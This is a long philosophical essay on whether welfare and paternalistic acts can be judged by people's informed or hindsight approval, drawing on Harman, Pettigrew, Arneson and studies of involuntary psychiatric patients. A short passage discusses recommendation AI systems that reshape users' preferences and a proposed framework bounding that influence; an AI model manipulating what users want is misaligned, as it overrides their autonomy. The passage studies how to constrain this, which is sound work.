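Murphy's proposal has to deal with cases like those in Loeb (1995), *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass that contains poison, and someone who mistakes the defence lawyer for the accused wants to see him hanged. Both would lose their desire if they learned the truth, and this seems like an improvement. According to Heathwood, many philosophers think such defective desires are a decisive objection to theories that count actual desires.

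As with the cyclist in the rain, the thirsty man's other actual desires explain why he shouldn't drink from the glass. He wants water, and he wants to stay alive. The philosopher Donald Hubin extends this to people who get what they thought they wanted and are disappointed. He takes their disappointment as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel accepts that this makes relying on actual desires much more plausible. But Enoch can ask Hubin why only some actual desires should count.

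A stricter actualist won't discount misinformed desires at all. A student might be set on becoming a philosopher and get annoyed when anyone tries to tell him what the work is like, though he would lose interest if he listened. A theory that relies only on informed desires gives his enthusiasm no weight, which seems disrespectful. Ignorance can also be part of what makes something good. The beginning of a friendship is exciting partly because neither person knows the other well, and an informed self who knew everything about both of them would miss that excitement.

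The endorsement rule could take account of the student's enthusiasm by giving some weight to his actual verdict. But actual verdicts aren't enough, because people often have no verdict on what others do to them without their knowledge. The doctor could start from the patient's actual wish not to be deceived and work out that she would object to the lie. That still means asking what she would say if she knew about the lie, but it doesn't require imagining any other change in her.

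### Choosing an idealisation

The same problems arise for a proposal about artificial intelligence. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on it. He called this "coherent extrapolated volition". Such an AI would have to predict what individual people would want, and its predictions could depend on what point in a person's life it started from and what it had the imagined person learn first.

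Yudkowsky's proposal can tolerate some error, which is an advantage over a theory of welfare, because it is a method for finding out roughly what people value and not a definition of what is good for them. He proposed looking at a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Another suggestion, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and trade like members of a parliament. No version would have to live every life and then forget it, but none could compare all the lives either. Someone would also have to decide which versions to include and, if the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, how to treat them.

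In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith argues that nothing outside a person's own attitudes shows which way of idealising her is right. She might trust a version of herself who had become far more intelligent, or one who had changed only in response to arguments. She uses her existing values to judge which changes are learning and which are corruption, but those values may not settle the matter. He thinks we can hope that different idealisations will agree, and accept that there may be no answer where they don't. He also thinks people sometimes have to decide what to care about instead of waiting to find out.

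Suppose the dying patient is terrified of death. If her informed self keeps this fear, she may prefer not to hear about the cancer. If the doctor imagines her informed self without the fear because he considers it irrational, she may well want to know so that she can see her brother. The facts about the scan are the same in both versions, so the doctor has to judge whether it is reasonable to fear death. Sugden and a co-author make a similar point about economics, saying that "complete information" and "unlimited cognition" are unavoidably evaluative ideas.

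### Whether utilitarians have the same problem

A preference utilitarian who counts informed preferences faces all the difficulties described here, because the total depends on numbers that informed selves supply. Sobel's history of the informed self begins with Mill, who faces a version of them too. Mill held that one pleasure is better than another if people who know both prefer it. If experiencing one pleasure changes how a person experiences the other, these people may disagree for the same reason as the philosopher's informed selves.

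Bentham's hedonism does better, because it doesn't need anyone to judge both careers from the inside. How happy the philosopher would be in Oxford and how happy she would be in Sweden are separate facts about her feelings, and neither depends on the order in which someone imagines the two careers. A hedonist still needs a scale on which to compare them, which may be hard to find if the pleasures of an argument and a dance tune are very different.

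Utilitarians who believe that welfare doesn't depend on people's attitudes can also answer Enoch. They can treat an informed person's preference as evidence of what is good for her, as a watch is evidence of the time. Fumagalli discusses a similar view, on which preferences are reliable evidence of welfare when people want to benefit themselves and judge well how to do so. If the philosopher's informed selves disagree, at least one has misjudged what is good for her, unless the two careers are equally good. Someone who holds the endorsement rule can't explain the disagreement this way if approval is what makes the friend's recommendation right.

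But these utilitarians first have to say what welfare is. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist can agree on every fact about the deceived patient's illness and still disagree about how good her six months were, so more information won't settle the argument. Asking well-informed people which theory is right would only raise the question of how to inform them.

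## Hindsight, luck and judges changed by the act

People usually know more about an action afterward than they did beforehand. The endorsement rule could therefore rely on hindsight verdicts, which people give once they know how the action turned out. But the outcome may have depended on luck, and people's values may have changed by the time they judge the action, sometimes because of the action itself.

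### Probable approval and expected approval

Suppose a financial adviser can put a client's savings into a scheme that has a 95 per cent chance of a gain worth 1 unit to her and a 5 per cent chance of a loss worth 100. To find the expected value of investing, multiply each result by its probability and add:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0, so a utilitarian who goes by expected welfare would leave the money alone.

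Now suppose the adviser goes by the client's verdict in hindsight, and that she will approve of the investment if it makes money and disapprove if it doesn't. An adviser who maximises the chance of her approval will invest, because that chance is 95 per cent. But if the strength of her approval or disapproval is proportional to what she gains or loses, its expected value is −4.05, the same as the expected welfare, so an adviser who maximises expected strength won't invest.

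Maximising the chance of approval ignores how bad the loss is, just as Hugh's ratings did when they led his machine, Arthur, to cross the bridge. The advice also depends on how we divide up the client's affairs. Suppose the adviser finds fourteen independent schemes like this one. The client will probably approve of each investment by itself. But the chance that all fourteen succeed is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent, and one loss would wipe out the gains from the other thirteen, so she will probably disapprove of the fourteen together. Under this rule, the adviser should therefore make every investment but reject the package, although the package consists of the same investments.

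Going by the chance of approval is attractive because the client only has to say yes or no. Going by the expected strength of her approval or disapproval requires a scale on which her anger at losing is a hundred times her satisfaction at winning. A defender of hindsight should accept the need for such a scale, because it makes little sense to consult someone about a risk and then ignore how much she minds the worst result. If numbers aren't available, the adviser could ask what the client would say if she knew the odds but not the result. She would presumably refuse the gamble, but her answer would no longer be a hindsight verdict.

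### Endorsing the result or the decision

Dana Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, describes a parent who risks a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money without thinking the parent was justified in gambling with it. Howard counts the child as endorsing the decision only if the child thinks it was justified.

If the client judges the adviser's decision by what the adviser knew, she can be glad of the money and still say the adviser should never have risked her savings. She would say the same about the risk if the scheme had failed. Judging this way removes the influence of luck, but also most of what knowing the result was supposed to add. It also requires her to separate the decision from its result, which people may find difficult. Studies of retrospective approval can test whether they do.

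Utilitarians who judge by actual consequences must say the lucky investment was right, while those who judge by expected consequences say it was wrong. A defender of the endorsement rule can use the client's verdict on the result to assess how things turned out for her, and the expected strength of her verdicts to guide the adviser. Neither use gives the defender a reason to prefer the action she would probably approve of.

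### Two acts and two later selves

Knowing how an action turned out is different from having been changed by it. Suppose someone can do A or B, and that each would turn her into a person who either approves of what she did or regrets it. There are four possibilities:

| | After B, she approves of B | After B, she regrets B |
|---|---|---|
| After A, she approves of A | She will be glad either way | Hindsight favours A |
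| After A, she regrets A | Hindsight favours B | She will regret it either way |

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example of being glad either way. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love it and prefer having had it to having had the other. Her hindsight verdicts therefore support both choices, though it seems clear that she should wait. (The child she conceives now would exist only because of that choice, which raises a separate question.)

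Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, will regret her choice either way. She is planning a novel that would meet her present literary standards. But writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. In a similar case from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry and married if you stay single.

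Bykvist concluded that how you would feel about a life you never lead is irrelevant to what you should do for your own sake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if you marry, you will rate marriage at 6 and single life at 8. If you stay single, you will rate marriage at 5 and single life at 3. Either way, you will prefer the life you didn't choose. But you will rate your actual life at 6 if you marry and at 3 if you don't, so marrying is better for you.

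Pettigrew makes a similar comparison with two imaginary pills. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The other makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers two menus, one with the first pill followed by the sorbet and the other with the second pill followed by the ice cream. On the first menu you wish you had the ice cream, and on the second you are glad you don't have the sorbet. The first menu is still obviously better, because you love your dessert.

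The endorsement rule can give the right answer here if the diner judges the whole menu. A diner enjoying the sorbet can wish it were chocolate and still be glad she didn't take the other pill. But comparing her love of one dessert with her hatred of another raises the same problem of scale as the philosopher's ratings of Oxford and Sweden.

### When "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad reason

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case in which the reasoning seems sound. Choosing between an evening working on a paper and a film, she realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. But Harman thinks it would be plainly bad reasoning for a fourteen-year-old girl to conclude in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love him and be glad he exists.

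One problem is that the same reasoning also supports waiting, because if the girl waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. Harman doesn't think this fully explains the mistake, because people often take being glad either way as a sign that both options are reasonable. Having a baby at fourteen isn't reasonable, even though the girl would be glad she did it.

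Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it and be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge their value. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs are supposed to match the truth, which doesn't change, so you can treat your better-informed later self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people come to love particular others. The young mother can admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably be glad that her son exists. At fourteen she had no son to love, so she couldn't use that love as a reason to conceive him.

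This is a serious difficulty for hindsight verdicts, because the mother isn't misinformed or irrational, so correcting her facts and logic wouldn't change her verdict. Harman concludes that gladness is usually evidence that a choice is good, but not what makes it good. For example, Harman should work on her paper because that will make the paper better, which is also why she will be glad she did. Gladness is not good evidence if it will be unreasonable, rest on misleading information, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

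Comparing how glad people will be doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can only just look after them and keep her career. A fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off. If she has the baby, she will find the thought of the child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased at having been sensible. She will be gladder if she has the baby, but she still shouldn't have it. A utilitarian can explain this by counting the losses to the whole family, while a defender of hindsight has to explain why Mary shouldn't follow her strongest verdict.

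Harman also leaves open whether hindsight might mislead when a person would reach the same verdict whichever choice she made. She worries that people might have reasonable aversions as well as reasonable attachments. Someone might do what was best and reasonably wish she hadn't, although if she had refused, it would have been reasonable for her to be glad. Judging by hindsight would then clearly favour the wrong act.

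A person's verdict can change with time even if her character doesn't. Harman discusses an example from Parfit in which you can have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday you would choose the one on Sunday. But if you woke on Sunday unable to remember whether you had already had the operation, you would hope that you had, even though it would have hurt more, because then it would be over. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable. If so, a surgeon who wants the patient's approval has to decide which day's preference to follow.

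Pettigrew goes further than Harman and thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is always deeply mistaken reasoning, because it leaves out what you want now and compares the life you will have with one you won't. He thinks you should instead compare how much you would value each life if you led it, and take your present preferences into account. Deborah will value her child equally whichever one she has, so her present preference for a child without the illness determines what she should do. This gives the right answer, but it makes Deborah's present wishes decisive when the child's illness seems to matter more.

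### Experiences nobody can imagine in advance

Deborah has a fair idea of what loving a child will be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers experiences that people can't properly imagine until they have them, and that change what they care about. Suppose you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful but that you can't understand this as a human. Paul thinks that having a first child can be like this. You can't decide by imagining how much you will value the new life, because you don't yet know what that life would be like.

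Paul suggests that you might choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who you will become. Pettigrew discusses another reply, which is to treat your future values as one more uncertain fact. If most people like you are glad they became parents, you can assign a probability to being glad yourself. Paul objects that it would be inauthentic to base a decision about your own life on other people's reports.

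This objection seems weaker when people choose for someone else. Hearing parents can't know from experience what a deaf childhood is like, but Howard points out that they can ask deaf adults. The parents would be taking their child's future attitudes seriously, not giving up responsibility for their own lives.

But the parents can't learn from other people's reports whether those attitudes justify the choice. If every vampire recommends being a vampire, you can be fairly sure that you will approve of becoming one, but the bite may make people approve of anything a vampire does. Good evidence about what you will say later therefore solves only one of the two parts of Paul's problem.

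### Approval that the act produces

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of the hindsight test for parents, in which a parent who overrides a child's wishes is betting that the child will come to see the wisdom of it. Howard agrees that this is an appealing way to think about piano lessons but doubts that predicted approval can justify a decision by itself. She supports this partly with a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who was explaining on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically.

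The clown's approval seems to do nothing to justify what his father did. John Rawls gave a similar example of a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient abandon her philosophical beliefs and approve of the treatment. If the psychiatrist says the treatment will make her glad she had it, he has explained what will cause her approval but hasn't justified treating her.

Howard thinks Rawls dismissed later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, including our upbringing and the people we meet. A patient may also have reasons for her new values that she can defend regardless of how she got them. A musician's love of music may depend entirely on lessons she hated as a child, but her approval of the lessons still seems to count for something.

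Howard uses Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences to explain what is wrong in the clown's case. On this account, a preference is adaptive if a person forms it unconsciously in response to having fewer options. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Other philosophers define adaptive preferences by the oppression that caused them, or by the poor quality of what people settle for. Under Elster's definition, the father only has to accept that breaking his son's legs closes off many other lives, not that clowning is a bad life. He then can't tell whether his son will value clowning for its own sake or will make the best of what is left.

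Howard proposes considering the attitudes a person would have under every relevant option. A Fratellini son with sound legs would hardly wish that his father had broken them, and there would be no reason to suspect him of making the best of things. This comparison doesn't settle every case. Harman and Howard both discuss parents deciding whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that would give him some hearing. Stevie may well be glad of whichever choice they make. Harman thinks they should choose the implant because deafness limits what people can do, while Howard doubts that a deaf life is worse.

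Adaptive preferences are also a problem for preference utilitarianism, as Elster argued. If only satisfaction counts, the clown's satisfied preferences count as much as anyone else's, however he came to have them. A utilitarian can still object to the pain and to the risk that the boy will hate clowning. But if someone adapts to a bad situation and ends up fully satisfied, a preference utilitarian has no remaining grounds for objection.

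### Arneson's pill

In 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would do this deliberately. In his example, he is married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace these attachments with desires that are easier to satisfy, like those for television and mindless work. He would leave behind everyone and everything he now loves, but he would satisfy more of his desires over his lifetime.

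Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arneson's present desires would bring him 80 units of satisfaction over the rest of his life. The desires the pill would give him would bring 100, less 10 for the old wishes it leaves frustrated. A preference utilitarian who looks only at Arneson's welfare should want him to take the pill, because 90 is more than 80. If nobody else is worse off and there are no harmful side effects, the utilitarian should, for the same reason, favour slipping it into his coffee.

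Arneson would be glad either way. After taking the pill he would have no wish to go back, and if he refused it he would be happy with Sam. Parfit's appeal to global preferences deals with the addict's case but not this one, because the pill would replace Arneson's global preferences too.

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes the example so that the pill makes Arneson want only to learn more about the world. This makes it harder for an objective-list theorist to reject the pill, since knowledge is on most lists. Arneson would also be happier and more fulfilled by every general measure of how his life seems to him, so hedonists and preference utilitarians would agree that the pill was good for him.

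Rawls complained that views like this turn people into "bare persons", ready to give up any attachment for a more satisfying life. St. Jules thinks Arneson may choose to be such a person, but that it would be worse for him to take the pill if he prefers to keep his attachments. Giving him the pill goes against wishes he already has, whereas leaving him alone doesn't frustrate the new desires, because nobody will ever have them unless he takes it.

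A utilitarian could reply that people often neglect their future interests. A child who refuses to go to the dentist is wrong about what is best for her, and Arneson may be making the same mistake. But the child will want to be free of toothache whether or not she goes, whereas Arneson will want the new life only if someone gives him the pill.

Utilitarians can also say that forcing people to take pills would destroy trust, and that in practice nobody could be confident enough of the benefits. St. Jules accepts these reasons but doesn't think they explain what is wrong in Arneson's case. Another possible reply is that satisfaction before and after the pill can't be compared, but this wouldn't give us a reason to protect the person from taking it. Arneson observed that, on this view, we should be "neither glad nor sad" if a friend took the pill by accident.

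If the endorsement rule uses Arneson's verdict at the time of the choice, he can refuse the pill even if his life would go better with it, so we don't have to show that the pill is bad for him. The rule loses this advantage if it uses only hindsight verdicts, because he will approve afterwards of whatever we do.

### In defence of changing what people want

A preference is satisfied when the world matches it, so if someone has a banana but wants an apple, you can satisfy her either by giving her an apple or by getting her to want the banana. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a preference utilitarian has no basic reason to prefer the first way, and that the second is sometimes right.

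Her first example is Ann, a teenager who desperately wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons won't fix. A parent who wants Ann to have satisfied preferences could encourage her interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk music. When Ann is older, she wants to honeymoon in the mountains, but her fiancé, Ben, wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both, and they refuse to go separately. Someone who gets Ben to look forward to the mountains helps them both without either having to give way.

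Ann might also want people to leave her ambitions alone. Zinke replies that this is a preference too, so a utilitarian can change it first. If Ann has a further preference about that one, the utilitarian should start with the highest-order preference or change them all at once. Zinke allows that a preference might refer to itself, as when someone wants nobody to interfere with this very wish. Changing such a preference frustrates it, but the satisfaction of all the person's new preferences may still outweigh this.

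Zinke then imagines an extreme case, a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, she will strongly want that to be true. Maximising satisfaction would require us to connect everyone to the machine, which Zinke finds hard to accept.

Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences where we can, and change them only if we can't. This rule would let Ann's parents buy her paints, and it would keep everyone out of the machine. But Zinke thinks the natural reasons for the rule concern people's autonomy or identity, and someone who values only satisfied preferences can't appeal to these reasons. A preference utilitarian can say that manipulation usually backfires, but not that existing preferences come first because they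 belong to the person.

The endorsement rule gives a reason to put existing preferences first, but it makes Ann's case harder. She may object now to any attempt to change her ambitions but be grateful later. Her parents must decide whether her gratitude counts, even though they will have helped cause it.

### Choosing between the earlier and later selves

The simplest fix is to count only the verdict of the person as she is before the act, as the LessWrong post about a superintelligent AI suggested. This protects Arneson, but it also lets Ann veto her parents' encouragement and lets a child veto piano lessons, unless the child would already accept them if informed.

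It can also be unclear which earlier self to consult. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks. Parfit thinks she should refuse, partly because the older man is in an important sense a different person from the one she made the promise to. A rule that follows people's views at the time of the decision would favour the older man, while a rule that lets earlier wishes bind people would favour the young socialist. But earlier wishes can't always be decisive. One of Pettigrew's characters spent years wanting to be a musician and now cares only about physics, and few people would say she should return to music.

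Pettigrew's own solution is to give every self some weight. If α_0, α_1 and α_2 are the weights of a person's past, present and future selves, and U_0(a), U_1(a) and U_2(a) are the values they place on act a if she does it, then the value of the act is:

V(a) = α_0U_0(a) + α_1U_1(a) + α_2U_2(a).

The weights add up to 1. The future self in the formula is the one the act would produce, so U_2 can come from a different future self for each act.

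Aneri can become a conservation officer or join the police. Her past and present selves rate conservation at 6 and police work at 2. If she chooses conservation, she will still rate it at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will rate the job at 18. If her future self as a police officer has weight α, joining the police is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α, which is greater than 6 only if α is more than one quarter.

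Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are close to the present self's, because we tend to think people who change their values to suit their circumstances have sold out. Weight can also depend on shared memories and beliefs, or on sacrifices a past self made. In Arneson's example, the self after the pill would get little weight on most of these grounds.

A small weight may still not protect Pettigrew. If Aneri would come to rate police work at 402 instead of 18, a weight of just over one hundredth would make her join. Pettigrew expects more extreme future values to receive less weight, which would offset the higher satisfaction, but this works only if the weight falls quickly enough as satisfaction rises. It may also be reasonable to care less about your own future self if you dislike its values, but it is less clear that other people may care less about that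 self. For example, a doctor shouldn't care less about a smoker's lungs at sixty just because the smoker will have become more conservative by then.

Requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve would block Arneson's pill without relying on weights. It would still allow changes that people want. Pettigrew describes Giang, who is very serious, would like to be a little less so, and expects to become more playful if he spends time with his friend Gail. He approves now and will approve later. But the requirement also rules out piano lessons for an unwilling child, and it forbids Cheragh both to write and not to write, since she will regret either. Someone could also get around the requirement by offering Arneson a hundred weak pills, each of which he is willing to take by the time he gets to it. He could then end up with a life that he would have rejected at the start.

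Another repair is to ban any verdict that the act itself produced. Harman discusses a similar suggestion from Caspar Hare, that a fact that depends on your doing something can't justify doing it. The ban explains why neither Deborah nor the psychiatrist can appeal to later gladness. Harman objects that it doesn't explain every failure. If someone will have a reasonable aversion to the best act whether or not she does it, her later verdict doesn't depend on what she does, but following it would still be a mistake. Howard's point about upbringing suggests that the ban is also too broad, because it would exclude the musician's gratitude. A narrower ban could exclude approval only when the person couldn't give reasons for it to someone the act hadn't changed. The musician could probably pass this test, but so could a clever vampire.

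St. Jules proposes a similar ban within a theory of welfare. On a "preference-affecting" view, it is good to satisfy preferences but not to create satisfied ones. One version counts only the preferences that people will have whatever we do, so the new desires the pill gives Arneson can't make up for his losses. This version is closer to the endorsement rule, but it no longer requires maximising total satisfaction. A compromise would count new satisfactions only when they exceed some threshold. St. Jules rejects this because a big enough gain could still justify forcing the pill on Arneson.

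### A formal version

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine hindsight with a limit on manipulation. They consider AI systems, such as recommendation engines, that change what their users want, and propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of the user's well-being over time, subject to several constraints. One constraint, "reflective endorsement", requires the user to be reasonably content with what happened when she looks back on it.

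Let τ be the whole history of the interaction, including how the user's beliefs and preferences changed, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is with that history, judged by those final preferences. It is high if she thinks some readily available change to the history would have been better. The constraint requires D_refl to be at most a tolerance ε_refl.

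Arneson's pill would easily pass this test, since his final preferences are the ones it gave him. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a constraint on influence, which limits how far the user's expected preferences under the system may differ from those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One limit applies to the difference at each step, and another to the sum of the differences over all steps. The limit for each step would stop Arneson's pill, and the limit on the total could stop the hundred weak ones.

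Kanwal and Tran's framework is a sketch, and they say the limits and the baseline are moral choices it doesn't settle. They also acknowledge that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. To help an alcoholic stop drinking, a system might have to greatly change what he wants.

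## What people say afterwards

Psychiatrists sometimes treat people against their will because they believe the patients will later be glad of it. The philosopher Rosemary Carter called such later approval "subsequent consent" and used it to justify overriding a person's wishes for their own good. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called the same argument for compulsory hospital admission the "thank you" theory. Researchers can ask patients afterwards whether they are thankful, whereas they cannot interview a hypothetical informed self.

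### Needing hospital and being glad of it

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, describe an early study in which Kane and colleagues interviewed 75 involuntary patients after admission, then interviewed 35 who had strongly objected again before discharge. Those patients' views had become more favourable. But people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, whatever has happened in between.

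Gardner and colleagues tried to follow all their patients, whatever the patients had said at first. Between 1992 and 1994 they interviewed 433 people, 293 admitted voluntarily and 140 involuntarily, within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They reached 270 of the 433 again about a month after discharge, when the patients were living at home and no longer had to accept treatment.

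Among the patients who answered both times, 64 had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital. When asked again, 33 of them (52 per cent) said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had initially thought they needed to be there changed their minds.

The 52 per cent figure overstates the support for the theory, because it includes people who had doubts about hospital but went in voluntarily. Of those who entered involuntarily and said they didn't need to be there, only about two in five changed their minds, while 61 per cent still said so afterwards.

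Patients who changed their minds didn't seem grateful either. Gardner and colleagues asked at both interviews how much choice, control and freedom people had had over going into hospital, how fairly others had treated them, and how they felt about the admission. The answers hardly changed, which suggests that "thank you" is the wrong name for what these patients said. A better mood at the second interview is also unlikely to explain why they changed their minds, since it should have improved their other answers too.

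Other researchers have found the same gap. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of the South African patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there. Many of the patients interviewed for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* later accepted that inpatient or compulsory treatment had been necessary, particularly to improve their nutrition, but remained negative about the experience. *Coercion in psychiatric care*, a review, cites a Swedish-led study by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51 per cent of committed patients and 38 per cent of voluntary patients said that someone had violated them as a person during their care.

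These patients resemble the dying patient who agrees that a lie gave her a better six months and still objects to it. A utilitarian would weigh the resentment against how much the treatment helped. Under the endorsement rule, the resentment may mean that the patient doesn't endorse the treatment, so it matters whether researchers ask "Did you need it?", "Are you glad?" or "Were they right to force you?" A patient can answer yes to the first question and no to the other two.

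The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, makes a more modest claim for later approval. He thinks that if a "reasonable number" of patients come to approve, this shows that doctors may have been right not to give the earlier refusal too much weight. He doesn't think it cancels the refusal.

It is hard to say what number would be reasonable, and the number also depends on which patients the doctor has in mind. Of 23 people who denied both needing hospital and having a mental illness, only eight later changed their minds about hospital. Among those who denied needing hospital, 20 of the 45 who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who didn't. These groups are small, but a psychiatrist who went by the chance of later approval would tend not to admit the people who most firmly deny being ill. Some of them may be in the greatest danger, while others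 may be right. Gardner and colleagues could not tell which admissions were clinical errors.

### Patients nobody could ask

Larger studies in Europe have found more approval. Researchers in eleven countries interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission. After one month, the share who thought the admission had been right ranged from 39 to 71 per cent across countries. After three months, the range was 46 to 86 per cent. Approval seems to grow with time, but the number of respondents fell from 1,809 to 1,613 between the two follow-ups, so part of the increase could come from unhappy patients dropping out.

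Patients who aren't interviewed can make a large difference to the approval rate. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports interviews with 1,353 people in ten European countries after three months, about two thirds of its sample. Of those interviewed, 62.6 per cent approved of their admission. The rate for the whole sample would be about 42 per cent if everyone missed had disapproved, and about 75 per cent if they had all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone can't show whether most of the original patients approved.

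Some patients drop out before the first interview. For *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, Priebe and colleagues recruited patients detained under England's mental health law between 2003 and 2005. Ward staff had to agree before a researcher could approach a patient, and the patient then had to give written consent. A patient who was very angry with the hospital might well refuse to take part.

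Those who do answer may feel some pressure to agree, because a patient who wants to go home has a reason to say that the doctors were right. Gardner and colleagues told patients that their answers were confidential and that the interviewer belonged to a research team, which probably reduced this pressure. But the South African patients answered at discharge, and 11 per cent of those in the ten-country study were still in hospital after three months.

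In the ten-country study, 57.7 per cent of patients whom staff had medicated by force thought the admission justified, compared with 64.6 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for other factors. They found no significant difference for seclusion or physical restraint. Forced medication may have turned people against the admission, or staff may have used it mainly on those who already objected most.

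All these researchers interviewed people who had gone into hospital. Nobody interviewed those whom doctors had considered committing but sent home, who might have been equally glad of the decision. Like Pettigrew's Deborah, a patient might be glad either way. The interviews show how people judge a decision after living with it, but not whether they would have been less glad of the alternative.

The approval may also be a form of adaptation. Someone who has spent a month on a ward has a motive to believe the month wasn't wasted, and staff have spent that month explaining her illness to her. If she accepts their explanation, an interviewer may find it hard to tell whether she has understood something about herself or got used to what happened.

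### Patients who regain capacity

A better test would consult only people who had recovered the ability to judge. In *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity*, Owen, David and colleagues (2009) start from the principle that doctors should respect people's treatment decisions unless they lack mental capacity, roughly the ability to understand and weigh the relevant information. They were especially interested in patients who lacked capacity when doctors treated them against their will and later regained it.

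Most people who regained capacity approved of their treatment in retrospect, including those whose wishes the doctors had overridden. Patients who regained capacity were also more likely to approve than those who didn't. Owen and colleagues concluded that this should ease some of the worry about psychiatrists deciding for such patients.

Interviewing someone who has regained capacity may be the closest a researcher can get to interviewing an informed self. She is the same person, knows what the doctors did, and can reason about it better than before. She knows far less than Railton's A+, but she may not need to know more.

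One difficulty is that a patient who agrees with her doctors that she was ill may look more capable to whoever assesses her, which would make it less surprising that patients judged capable approve of their treatment. Another is that people who recover are often those for whom the treatment worked, so they may approve because the result was good, as an investor might approve of a gamble that paid off.

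Patients who don't regain capacity may well not be thankful, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication*. A doctor can't know at admission who will recover. The views of those who regain capacity are also an uncertain guide to what the others would say if they could judge properly, because the treatment may have helped the others less.

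### Correcting one's own choices

In some experiments, participants correct their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied six principles of consistent choice, which economists call axioms. One is the independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you choose gamble A when offered A, B and C, you should also choose A when offered only A and B. Sen's dinner guest, who takes an apple only if another remains, breaks this principle.

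The 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first decided whether to have gambles chosen for them using each principle or to choose for themselves. The gambles had real prizes of up to $30. About 85 per cent wanted each principle used. To check that people weren't accepting any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that gives you B over A because you have just chosen A over B. About 10 per cent accepted these.

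Participants then chose among gambles in 33 problems, which the experimenters had selected because people often break the principles when answering them. Wanting to follow a principle didn't help people keep to it. Finally, participants saw each principle they had accepted beside their choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or do neither.

| Principle accepted and then broken | Number of violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
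|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six principles | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| The opposite principles | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the principle. Independence means that if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you should still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble. Stochastic dominance means you should choose one gamble over another if, for every amount, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

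When people revise a choice or a principle so that the two no longer conflict, Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this as correcting a mistake. On this reading, people mostly decided that their choices were wrong and the principle was right. This supports the idea of an informed self who reasons better than the actual person but still speaks for her, since the participants made the corrections themselves.

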